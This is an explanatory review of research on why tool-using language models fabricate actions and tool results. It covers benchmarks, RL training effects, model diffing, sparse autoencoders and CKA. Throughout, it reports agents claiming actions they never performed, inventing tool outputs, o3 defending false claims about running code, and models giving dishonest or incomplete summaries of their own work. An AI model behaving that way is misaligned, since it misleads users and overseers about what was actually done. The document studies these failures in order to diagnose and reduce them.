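# Comparing base and fine-tuned language models to find the internal causes of fabricated actions and tool results

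## Fabrication by tool-using models, and how two checkpoints are compared

A tool-using language model can call outside programs, such as a database search or a calculator, and read the results before it answers. Developers call a model that works through a whole task this way an agent. Agents sometimes fabricate, meaning that they report an action they did not perform or a result that no tool returned. To find the cause, researchers can compare two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), one from before a stage of training and one from after it, and look for what changed inside the model.

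In a made-up example of this behaviour, a user asks a warehouse agent how many units of item 4471 are in stock. The model calls the `get_stock` tool with that item number. The tool returns `{"status": "ok", "data": null}`, which means the query ran but found no record. The model replies, "There are 212 units of item 4471 in stock." The figure 212 appears nowhere earlier in the exchange.

### Three kinds of fabrication

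In the warehouse example, the model treated missing output as an answer. If the user had asked for fifty more units and the model had replied that the order was on its way without calling the ordering tool, it would have claimed an action it never took. If it had skipped `get_stock`, or named a stock tool the system does not have, and then given a figure as the tool's reply, it would have invented the output. All of these look like a normal answer to the user, but the processes inside the model that produce them may have little in common.

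Customer-service agents supply many examples of claimed actions. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer a $686 refund had gone through when the database held no record of it. Advani calls this "false success", a term that covers any claim of completion contradicted by the state of the system, including one made after a real call that did not do the job. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, labels these cases separately: "action hallucination" for an action absent from the log, and "outcome hallucination" for a claim of success despite contrary evidence. A survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), uses "execution hallucinations" for an agent's claims to have finished steps that it never carried out. The distinction between a failed call and no call matters when studying the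 model's internals, because the text the model has just processed contains contrary evidence after a failed call, whereas the only sign that no call was made is its absence from that text.

Invented output depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that executes a model's tool calls and feeds back the results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In one set of runs, the proprietary models executed no tool in 469 runs. In 462 of those, the model had written a tool call and immediately followed it with a final answer. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the episode before the call could run, so the user received a result the model had predicted. The open model Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through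 its native calling interface. Two checkpoints therefore have to run in the same harness before a difference between them can be attributed to training.

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "tool hallucination" to mean a call to an unregistered tool, or a call with arguments that the tool does not accept. A simple look-up in the list of registered tools will catch this error, which becomes a fabrication only if the model goes on to report a result. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) also measures "tool hallucination", and reports that it rises when developers train models to reason better, even on mathematics with no tools involved. That is a good reason to suspect that training contributes to fabrication, though a rise in bad calls does not necessarily mean a rise in invented results.

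For missing or corrupted output, the cleanest test is *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which forced the model to make a tool call and then always returned something unusable. A request for an account balance might return the string `#Zx!!`, and the model might then invent a balance or report `#Zx!!` as the balance. When the payload carried an error status, Gemini 2.5 Flash never misled the user under a deployment-style prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was redacted, 45.3% of its replies either gave a value anyway or made a false excuse for withholding one. Adding an instruction to print, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED cut misleading replies across all failure types from 14.10% to 0.87%. The weights were the same throughout, so the model could evidently tell usable payloads from unusable ones, and whether it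 did depended largely on the prompt.

Truncated payloads are harder to classify. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. They count this as fabrication and call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds on it. But the agent computed the sum from rows that the tool returned, so it is closer to an unnoticed error than to the invented 212, and there may be nothing inside the model that corresponds to making something up. Their results also suggest this. A prompt telling agents never to invent a value lowered fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, but did not reduce it for truncated data.

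### Training stages and the word "base"

Developers usually build a tool-using model in four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses, which may include tool calls. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning (RL) with tools, the model attempts tasks, the training system executes its tool calls, and the model receives a reward if the outcome passes a check, such as a set of software tests. This order is common, but developers also repeat and mix stages.

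Each training stage could plausibly lead to fabrication. Pretraining text includes many terminal logs, in which a command is followed by its output, so a pretrained model that sees a command will tend to write the output itself, which is correct behaviour for a text predictor. The pattern Gurram observed, with a call and its answer in one stretch of text, may be left over from this. SFT can teach a model to state results as confidently as the writer of the training example did, even when the model lacks the writer's grounds for confidence. Raters who cannot see the tool log may prefer a complete answer to an honest report of failure, and an RL reward that checks only the final answer will sometimes reinforce a lucky guess. Comparing checkpoints is a way to test these hypotheses one stage at a time.

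Such tests are easy to misread, because "base model" has two meanings. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained Gemma 2 2B as the base and compares it with Google's chat version of the same model. Papers on reinforcement learning often use "base" for the model their own training started from, even when that model has already had instruction training. "Starting checkpoint" is a safer term for the model a training run began from, and "tuned model" for the result. If a starting checkpoint has already been through SFT, and a feature appears both there and in the tuned model, the later training did not create the feature, but SFT may have. Finding out requires a comparison with the pretrained model.

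### Activations, features and interventions

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. This vector is called an activation. Real activations have thousands of entries, but a toy one with three is enough to show how the methods work. The example here is (3, 4, 2), at the last token of the empty stock payload.

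Each layer reads a running sum called the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. The stream carries information through the network. If the stream held (1, 4, 2) and a layer added (2, 0, 0), the next layer would read (3, 4, 2).

Single entries in the list rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that tend to stand for one recognisable concept. Suppose (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "data is missing" and (0, 0, 1) for "a number comes next". The activation (3, 4, 2) then contains the missing-data feature at strength 5 and the number feature at strength 2, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). These two directions are at right angles, but a network that lets its features overlap a little can hold far more of them than it has neurons. This idea is known as the superposition hypothesis,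 and *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) starts from it.

Researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find them. The SAE learns to rewrite each of many activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Given (3, 4, 2), a good SAE would return 5 for one feature, 2 for another and zero for the rest. The features come unlabeled, and researchers name each one by reading the passages on which it is most active. A name such as "data is missing" is therefore an interpretation and may be wrong.

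Interventions can test whether a feature influences the reply. Ablation removes the feature's contribution and lets the model continue. In the toy example, subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activation leaves (0, 0, 2). Steering adds a vector to the activation, and adding (1.2, 1.6, 0) raises the missing-data feature from 5 to 7. If the feature does what its label suggests, ablation should make the invented stock figure more likely and steering should make it less likely. If neither makes any difference, the feature may track missing data without influencing the reply. Steering vectors do not have to come from an SAE, and researchers often compute them by subtracting average activations on one set of prompts from those on another.

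### Model diffing and its three possible answers

Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to study how they differ. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program, so a reviewer doesn't have to reread the rest. Researchers had compared neural networks for decades before the phrase existed, but much of that work scored how similar two whole sets of activations were, without identifying which concepts differed. Lindsey and colleagues trace the problem in its present form to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led the team, presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. In November of that year, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a public post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), explained that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

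The analogy holds only if fine-tuning makes few changes. Minder and colleagues expect this because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining. Their expectation is reasonable for ordinary chat training, but less so for long runs of reinforcement learning. Several tools now exist for comparing the models. One is the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two or more models at once, which gives each feature a separate direction in each model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead take an SAE dictionary made before fine-tuning and train it further to see how its features change. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published crosscoder study of fabricated tool output. Most of the evidence concerns related behaviours, such as false statements of fact and refusals, so applying any of it to the warehouse agent requires an inference.

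Suppose the tuned model invents the stock figure and its starting checkpoint does not. Training may have created a new feature. The tuned model would then have a direction, perhaps for "give a figure regardless of what the tool returned", that plays no part in the starting checkpoint's activations on any input.

Training may instead have changed when an existing feature activates, or how strongly. Both models would have the missing-data feature, but on the empty payload its activation might be 5 in the starting checkpoint and only 1 in the tuned model. Sethi and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well, since their model could recognise a failed retrieval but often did not use that ability. But they tested no earlier checkpoint, so they cannot show that training was responsible.

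The remaining possibility is that the tuned model inherited the feature unchanged and differs elsewhere. The missing-data feature might reach strength 5 in both models, while later layers in the tuned model no longer turn it into a report of failure. Or the starting checkpoint may have hardly ever called tools, so it never had an empty tool result to misreport.

Lindsey and colleagues saw signs of all three patterns when they compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of the pretrained model behind it. Of a million features, between four and five thousand belonged only to the tuned model, and a similar number only to the pretrained one. Nearly all the shared features had the same direction in both models. The team suspected that the few thousand exceptions were old concepts that the tuned model used in a new way, but did not investigate further. A feature that the method assigns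 only to the tuned model may not be new, however. Minder and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on Gemma 2 2B and found that the original crosscoder often assigned features to the tuned model alone when both models had them. They also consider it unproven that fine-tuning repurposes what pretraining built, as earlier studies had mostly guessed.

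## How often models fabricate before and after training

Before researchers search two checkpoints for the internal cause of fabrication, they need to know that one fabricates more often than the other on the same prompts. The closest published measurements are in *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin et al.), which tested a small open model at intervals during reinforcement learning. Most other studies test only finished models, but they show how much the rate can change with the prompt and the harness while the weights stay the same.

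### Requests that no available tool can meet

Yin and colleagues wanted requests that a model could not fulfil. They took 349 tools from an existing safety benchmark and had ChatGPT-4o write two queries for each. Human reviewers then removed the queries that a model could partly answer from general knowledge, which left 296 tools.

In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, such as one that looks up restaurant addresses, but the system prompt lists no tools. In the distractor-tool test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the system prompt offers an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the correct reply is for the model to say that it doesn't have the necessary tool.

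Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies. It was instructed to count a reply as a hallucination if it said the missing tool existed, called the tool, or simply answered the question. Explaining how the user might call the tool, if they had it, did not count. One failing reply, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, contained both a false claim to have used the address tool and an invented address for the Blue Elephant Restaurant, 123 Delicious St, Foodville. A bare call to a nonexistent tool also counts as a hallucination, and the published rates do not separate such calls from invented addresses, so the rates are best read as an upper limit on fabrication.

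The distractor-tool test is also flawed because its system prompt includes an instruction that the model needs to call functions, and a model that takes this literally will call one. The version for reasoning models adds an instruction to think first. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed 99.7% of these tests without any extra reasoning training, so training could hardly raise its failure rate. The no-tool test allows a fairer comparison because every model gets the same one-line prompt.

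### Rates during reinforcement learning

Yin and colleagues started their training experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Before they trained it further, the model failed 34.8% of the no-tool tests. They did not test the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, so these failures could come from pretraining, instruction training, or both.

They trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm. For each problem the model writes several attempts, and a checker gives each attempt a reward *r*. GRPO then scores every attempt against the rest of its group:

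*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one attempt in four succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt scores about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of a high-scoring attempt more likely and those of a low-scoring one less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting checkpoint. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training reinforces a lucky guess as much as a sound solution and discourages an honest report of being stuck as much as a wrong answer.

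The first experiment used SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that the model solves by combining several simulated tools. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps. As the model's reward on held-out tasks rose steadily, its failure rates on both hallucination tests also rose.

To check whether this was overfitting to tool use, Yin and colleagues ran GRPO again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Both failure rates rose again as the model got better at mathematics. Activations also moved much further from the starting checkpoint on tool queries than on mathematics. The team concludes that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning gives a model a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible content.

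Their experiments do not rule out another explanation. Every SynTool task comes with the tools it needs, and every GSM8K problem has an answer, so training on either set doesn't reward a model for saying that something cannot be done. A model could learn from either set that a solution is always available, which would hurt its performance on the no-tool test equally whether or not it reasoned aloud.

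To see how much the reasoning itself mattered, the team trained the starting checkpoint on SynTool in two ways, using the same data, reward function, optimiser and settings. In "direct" RL, the model called tools without writing any reasoning, while in "think-then-act" RL it had to write its reasoning first. The table gives the results, along with those of two attempts to repair the think-then-act model.

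| Model | No-tool failures | Distractor-tool failures | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After direct RL | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After think-then-act RL | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Think-then-act, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Think-then-act, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the large gap between 41.4% and 90.2% mainly to the reasoning step. But the think-then-act model gained 0.23 in reward over the starting checkpoint and the direct model only 0.06, so the think-then-act model may simply have learned more of everything SynTool teaches, including that the right tool is always available. Rough arithmetic supports the team's view, since no-tool failures rose by about 2.4 percentage points per 0.01 of reward in the think-then-act run and about 1.1 in the direct run.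 However, there is no reason to expect failures to rise linearly with reward, and the direct run's gain is so small that rounding alone would shift its figure noticeably. Comparing the two runs at equal reward would be fairer. The team saved checkpoints throughout its think-then-act training, so it may well have one with a reward near 0.28.

General damage to instruction following does not seem to be the cause. After think-then-act training, the model's score fell from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, which tests simple instructions, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in one request. Its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who checked only these three benchmarks would have concluded that training had improved the agent.

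### Attempts to undo the increase

The prompt included a warning not to use any tool that it did not provide, but this barely helped with the think-then-act model. The team concludes that the behaviour was too ingrained for a prompt to correct.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) did more. This method trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, by minimising

−log σ(β[(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻) − (*s*⁺ᵣₑ𝒻 − *s*⁻ᵣₑ𝒻)])

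Here *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the preferred and rejected responses, the terms marked "ref" are the same quantities for a frozen copy of the model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response by a wider margin than the frozen copy does. In half of the scenarios the tool was missing, and the preferred response was to say so, while the rejected one was to make up the tool and its output. In the other half the tool was available, and the preferred response was to call it, while the rejected one was to refuse to help. The team included this second half to stop the model from becoming passive.

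DPO cut no-tool failures from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the SynTool reward dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one prompt and one preference-training recipe, and they note that they did not try rewarding honest behaviour during RL. After DPO, the model still failed the no-tool test more often than the starting checkpoint did, so the preference training undid only part of the increase in failures.

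### Reasoning models and thinking modes

Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of published models or settings, and in every pair the one with more reasoning did worse on both tests. The size of the difference varied widely. No-tool failures rose from 3.4% to 29.4% between the instruction-tuned and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-4B, but only from 3.7% to 6.1% for Qwen3-235B, or from about 11 replies to 18. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, they rose from 1.0% to 4.4%. The larger models started from low rates, which rose by only a few percentage points.

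Some of these pairs are poorly suited to model diffing. The largest increase on the no-tool test, from 34.8% to 74.3%, is between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 7B model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. DeepSeek built that 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised for mathematics, so the two models in the pair differ by much more than one stage of training.

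Two other pairs involve no difference in weights. Users can switch the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on or off, and switching it on raised no-tool failures from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8B model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32B model. On the distractor-tool test, the 8B model's failures rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, although the separate prompt for reasoning models may account for some of this. Comparing weights can't explain these increases because the weights are the same in both modes. If the effect is real, it arises while the model writes its reasoning, and researchers would have to compare activations from the same checkpoint in the two modes.

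### Tools that run and return nothing usable

The warehouse agent described earlier did have the right tool, which ran and returned an empty result. Sethi and colleagues studied this situation with 1,024 requests to 16 fictional business systems, covering eight ways a tool can fail. Their main analysis uses the 688 requests that fell within the tool's stated purpose, because for the other requests a model could truthfully say that the tool did not cover the question.

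The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash misled the user, based on 86 requests per figure. The deployment prompt instructs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns, and the neutral prompt omits this instruction.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Server error, with an error status | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout, with an error status | 1.2% | 0.0% |
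| Redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Truncated data | 8.1% | 3.5% |

In the last six rows, the tool reported a status of "ok". The model misled users most when something filled the place of the answer, even a placeholder or a string of junk. Sethi and colleagues count repeating the junk as fabrication and do not publish a breakdown, so an unknown share of the two highest rates may be careless copying. When the result was empty, as in the warehouse case, the model misled the user in 7 of 86 replies (8.1%) under the deployment prompt. Collecting enough examples from a model like this one to study the internal cause of the invented 212 would take many prompts.

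Developers often take their system prompts from an agent framework, a ready-made package for building agents. Sethi and colleagues audited nine frameworks and found that none of their prompts includes instructions for when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which misled users in 12.06% of replies with the smolagents prompt, 13.41% with the LlamaIndex prompt and 24.67% with the CrewAI prompt. The last two rates are not strictly comparable with the first because the team measured them by replaying a single turn instead of running a live loop.

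The retrieval-status line mentioned earlier cut misleading replies from 14.10% to 0.87%, more than two other prompt changes did. Keeping the deployment prompt and adding an instruction to verify the tool's output lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with an instruction to verify lowered it to 4.51%. Sethi and colleagues think the status line works because it names a state, FAILED, that the model can report instead of answering. But the line also makes the model write a judgement before the answer, and this alone might keep the answer consistent with the judgement. We can't separate these explanations using only the three prompts tested. Either might help explain why the warning in Yin and colleagues' prompt did so little, since it forbade the use of missing tools and gave the model nothing else to write.

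Adding the status line to the framework prompts also reduced fabrication, though less completely. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the domains held out for testing. When a model wrote FAILED, the reply that followed was honest more than 99.6% of the time. When a model omitted the line, it fabricated in nearly half of its replies. The status line could be useful for comparing checkpoints because the model classifies the payload at a specific token, and researchers could compare activations at that token before and after training.

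Sethi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on three more models. All three had a higher fabrication rate with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one, by 17.49 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6.24 in gpt-oss-120b and 15.33 in gpt-oss-20b. The two gpt-oss models have public weights, so outside researchers can inspect their activations. The labels are somewhat uncertain because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family as the main test model, and a single human annotator checked only 30 of its verdicts.

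### Calls that the harness never ran

In Gurram's study of 13 agents, fabrication rates ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Most fabricated results came from a harness that accepted a final answer before the tool call had run. Gurram used a fixed rule to detect fabrication, and an LLM judge agreed with about 96% of its flags. But the rule missed around a third of the cases that the judge found, so these rates are lower bounds.

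Gurram measured a fabrication rate of zero for Qwen2.5-7B, while Yin and colleagues measured 34.8% for what appears to be the same model. Gurram's agents had suitable tools, and Qwen2.5-7B called one in 199 of its 200 runs, whereas Yin and colleagues removed the tools. Both figures can therefore be correct, but neither is the model's fabrication rate in general.

In Gurram's data, the fabrication rate is the share of runs that end without an executed tool call, multiplied by the share of those runs in which the model claims a result anyway. According to the judge's labels, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same overall rate, 14.0% and 14.5%. GPT-4.1-mini ended only 15% of its runs without an executed call but claimed a result in 28 of those 30, while GPT-4o-mini ended 60% of its runs that way and claimed a result in only 29 of those 120. If a stage of training doubled the fabrication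 rate, it might have made the model less likely to wait for its tools, or more willing to assert a result it never received. These changes would probably leave different traces in the activations, so a study of two checkpoints should report both quantities.

The scoring method also matters. Gurram scored the same runs with a crude text match, which looks for words from a reference text in the answer, and with a validator that recomputes what the tools should have returned. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4% of its answers right by the text match and 5.6% by the validator. Its invented answers passed the text match because they named the right city or event. Gurram was evaluating finished models, but an RL reward that worked like the text match would have rewarded Gemini for most of those inventions.

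All of these tools were simulated, so a pilot tested whether models behave differently with real ones. On a separate set of 80 tasks, four OpenAI models ran each task once with simulated tools and once with real web search, code execution, calculation and file reading. They fabricated in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference well within the 10-percentage-point margin for equivalence that Gurram had set in advance. GPT-4.1 was the exception. Its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools, and the margin of error was too wide to call the two conditions equivalent. In total, 33 pairs of runs had different outcomes. In 23 of these, the model had made a different decision about whether to call a tool before either tool did anything, which suggests ordinary variation between runs. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires repeated runs, because random variation could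 otherwise be mistaken for an effect of training.

### Explanations for o3, and the models that followed

The idea that reinforcement learning (RL) encourages fabricated actions became prominent in 2025, when the nonprofit lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues reported that o3 often generated false claims to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, it tended to produce further fabrications to support them, including a laptop on which it had supposedly run the program. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 and o4-mini use tools in the middle of their reasoning and learned to reason through large-scale RL. A test without tools may therefore have put o3 in a situation its training seldom covered.

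Transluce offered several possible causes, including that rewards for correct answers encourage blind guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* later made a similar argument about standard training and evaluation. According to TechSpot, Chowdhury also suggested that the kind of RL used for these models may amplify problems that earlier methods of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) had reduced. Yin and colleagues' rising curves are the best support so far for these explanations, subject to the reservations above about solvable tasks and unequal rewards.

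Transluce also hypothesizes that some of o3's fabrications come from discarded reasoning, because OpenAI's system did not carry the model's private reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next. If a user asked how the model had obtained a number, the model no longer had the text in which it had worked the number out and could only give a plausible account. In that case the cause would be the missing text, and researchers looking for a feature created by training could easily be misled. Discarded reasoning cannot explain Yin and colleagues' results, though, because their tests are single requests with no earlier turns.

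False claims about facts and about actions did not always follow the same pattern. According to TechSpot, OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated in 33% of cases and o4-mini in 48% on PersonQA, a test of questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, about the same as the 12.9% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The share for the reasoning version of GPT-5 was 4.5%. More reasoning evidently does not always lead to more false statements. These figures cover only factual claims, so a model could improve on them without becoming more truthful about its own actions.

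Anthropic's models provide evidence closer to the no-tool test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on prompts that ask for something the model has no means of doing. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of them, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for its successor, Opus 4.6. The older models often wrote a tool call followed by fake results, as if a shell or database had responded, whereas Mythos Preview wrote that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

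Models have also become more honest in reporting on completed work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes a test of how honestly a model summarises its own coding. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the rate of dishonest summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older and smaller Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5, the direct successor of Sonnet 4.6, hallucinates markedly less.

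Progress has been uneven across developers and tasks. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Such an omission may mislead a user about what the agent did as much as an invented result would. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to cover up missing work. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a study by the electronics company Oppo of about 1,000 reports from "deep research" agents, which search the web and write up what they find. Invented content accounted for nearly 20% of the errors. When an agent could not get into a database it had planned to analyse, it tended to keep the plan and fill the empty section with invented material.

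The differences between releases are large enough to be worth explaining, particularly the fall and recovery across Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But successive releases can differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, so researchers cannot tell from the scores which change was responsible. They need checkpoints from a single training run, and the small Qwen model remains the best public example.

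## Changes across whole layers after reinforcement learning

Yin and colleagues' small Qwen model failed more of the tool tests after reinforcement learning, even when that training used only school mathematics. To look for an internal cause, the team compared each layer's activations before and after the mathematics training, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA).

### How centered kernel alignment works

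Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare networks trained from different random starting points. Two such networks may do the same computation with their neurons in a different order, so there is little point in comparing the first neuron of one with the first neuron of the other. CKA instead measures whether the same pairs of inputs look alike to both networks. Researchers give both models the same inputs and record one layer's activations in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They subtract each column's mean and, in the linear version, compute

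CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and identical tables score 1.

This toy layer has two neurons. In the starting checkpoint, the first shows whether the warehouse tool returned a figure, and the second shows whether the user asked about stock or price. Models A and B are two possible results of training, and each has lost one of these distinctions.

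| Input | Starting checkpoint | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock question, figure returned | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Price question, figure returned | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Stock question, empty result | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Price question, empty result | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Every column already has a mean of zero. Multiplying the second columns of the starting checkpoint and Model A row by row and adding the products gives 4. All other pairs of columns give 0, so the top of the fraction is 4² = 16. The bottom is the product of ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖, which is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66, and the matching term for Model A, which is 4. The score is 16 / (5.66 × 4), or about 0.71.

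Model B also scores 0.71, although only Model A has stopped registering empty results, so the score alone does not distinguish the two models. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) likewise notes that CKA does not identify which features two models share.

A high CKA score can also be misleading. CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, so it would still be 1 if training swapped the two columns. Ignoring these differences is useful when comparing unrelated networks, but it could hide a real change between two checkpoints of one model. After the swap, a later layer that still used the first neuron to detect missing data would receive the topic of the question instead.

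Neurons with very large activations can also inflate CKA scores. Suppose both models had a third neuron with the value 10 on the first and last inputs and −10 on the other two. Model A's score would rise from 0.71 to 0.99995, though it would still have lost the distinction. This could matter for Qwen models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative of the model Yin and colleagues trained, and reports that one or two directions can hold most of the variance in the middle layers of models of this kind. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA to address this problem. Yin and colleagues mention no such step, so their scores may largely reflect a few dominant directions.

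A low CKA score also doesn't prove that a model has lost information. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved that when a network packs in more features than it has neurons, CKA depends on how it packs them as well as on which features it has. In their simulations, some pairs of networks with identical features scored lower than pairs that shared only some of their features. The proof's predictions are clearest for networks that pack their features in unrelated ways. Two checkpoints from one training run start with the same packing, so packing should affect their score less.

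### Mathematics inputs and tool inputs

Yin and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after GRPO training on GSM8K. CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.9 at every layer on mathematics problems like those in the training set, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests from their tool tests. They call this a "collapse" of tool representations and suggest that training on one domain unintentionally harmed another.

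A drop in the early layers is unusual. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning for translation and found the early layers almost unchanged. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found the largest changes in the last layers, across four models and three language tasks. Both studies used supervised training, and reinforcement learning may act differently. But something about the inputs may also have produced the drop, so this should be checked.

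The two sets of inputs differ in more than tool use. Only the mathematics problems resemble the training data, so the same gap might appear with history questions or recipes. A third set, unrelated to mathematics or tools, would have tested this. The tool requests may also be more alike than the mathematics problems, since many follow the pattern "Please use the … tool to …". CKA depends on the differences between inputs, so when those differences are small, a change of a given size lowers the score more.

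*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that CKA can greatly overestimate similarity when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Each of Yin and colleagues' tests has 296 requests, and each activation in this model has 3,584 dimensions, so the true similarity on tool inputs could be even lower than the published score. If the mathematics set was a different size, the bias would also distort the gap between the two curves.

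The strongest evidence against a collapse specific to tools is in the team's Appendix E, which examines their other training run, on SynTool's simulated tools. CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers on both SynTool and mathematics inputs, and the two curves stayed close in deeper layers. This run produced the think-then-act model, which failed most of the no-tool tests, so fabrication can evidently rise severely without the representations of tool inputs drifting much more than those of mathematics inputs. The comparison would be firmer if the team had used the same tool requests in both analyses, because SynTool tasks come with working tools and the requests in the no-tool test do not.

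Yin and colleagues instead take the appendix's results to suggest that training on SynTool pushes tool representations along exactly the dimensions where requests for missing tools become fragile. CKA cannot support this because it gives only one number per layer, which doesn't show the direction of the change. The appendix also reports similarity for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, the two kinds of computation inside each layer, before the model adds them to the residual stream. Similarity fell in both, slightly more in the MLP blocks, with no sudden drop at any one layer. This method did not locate a small group of components responsible for the fabrication, if one exists.

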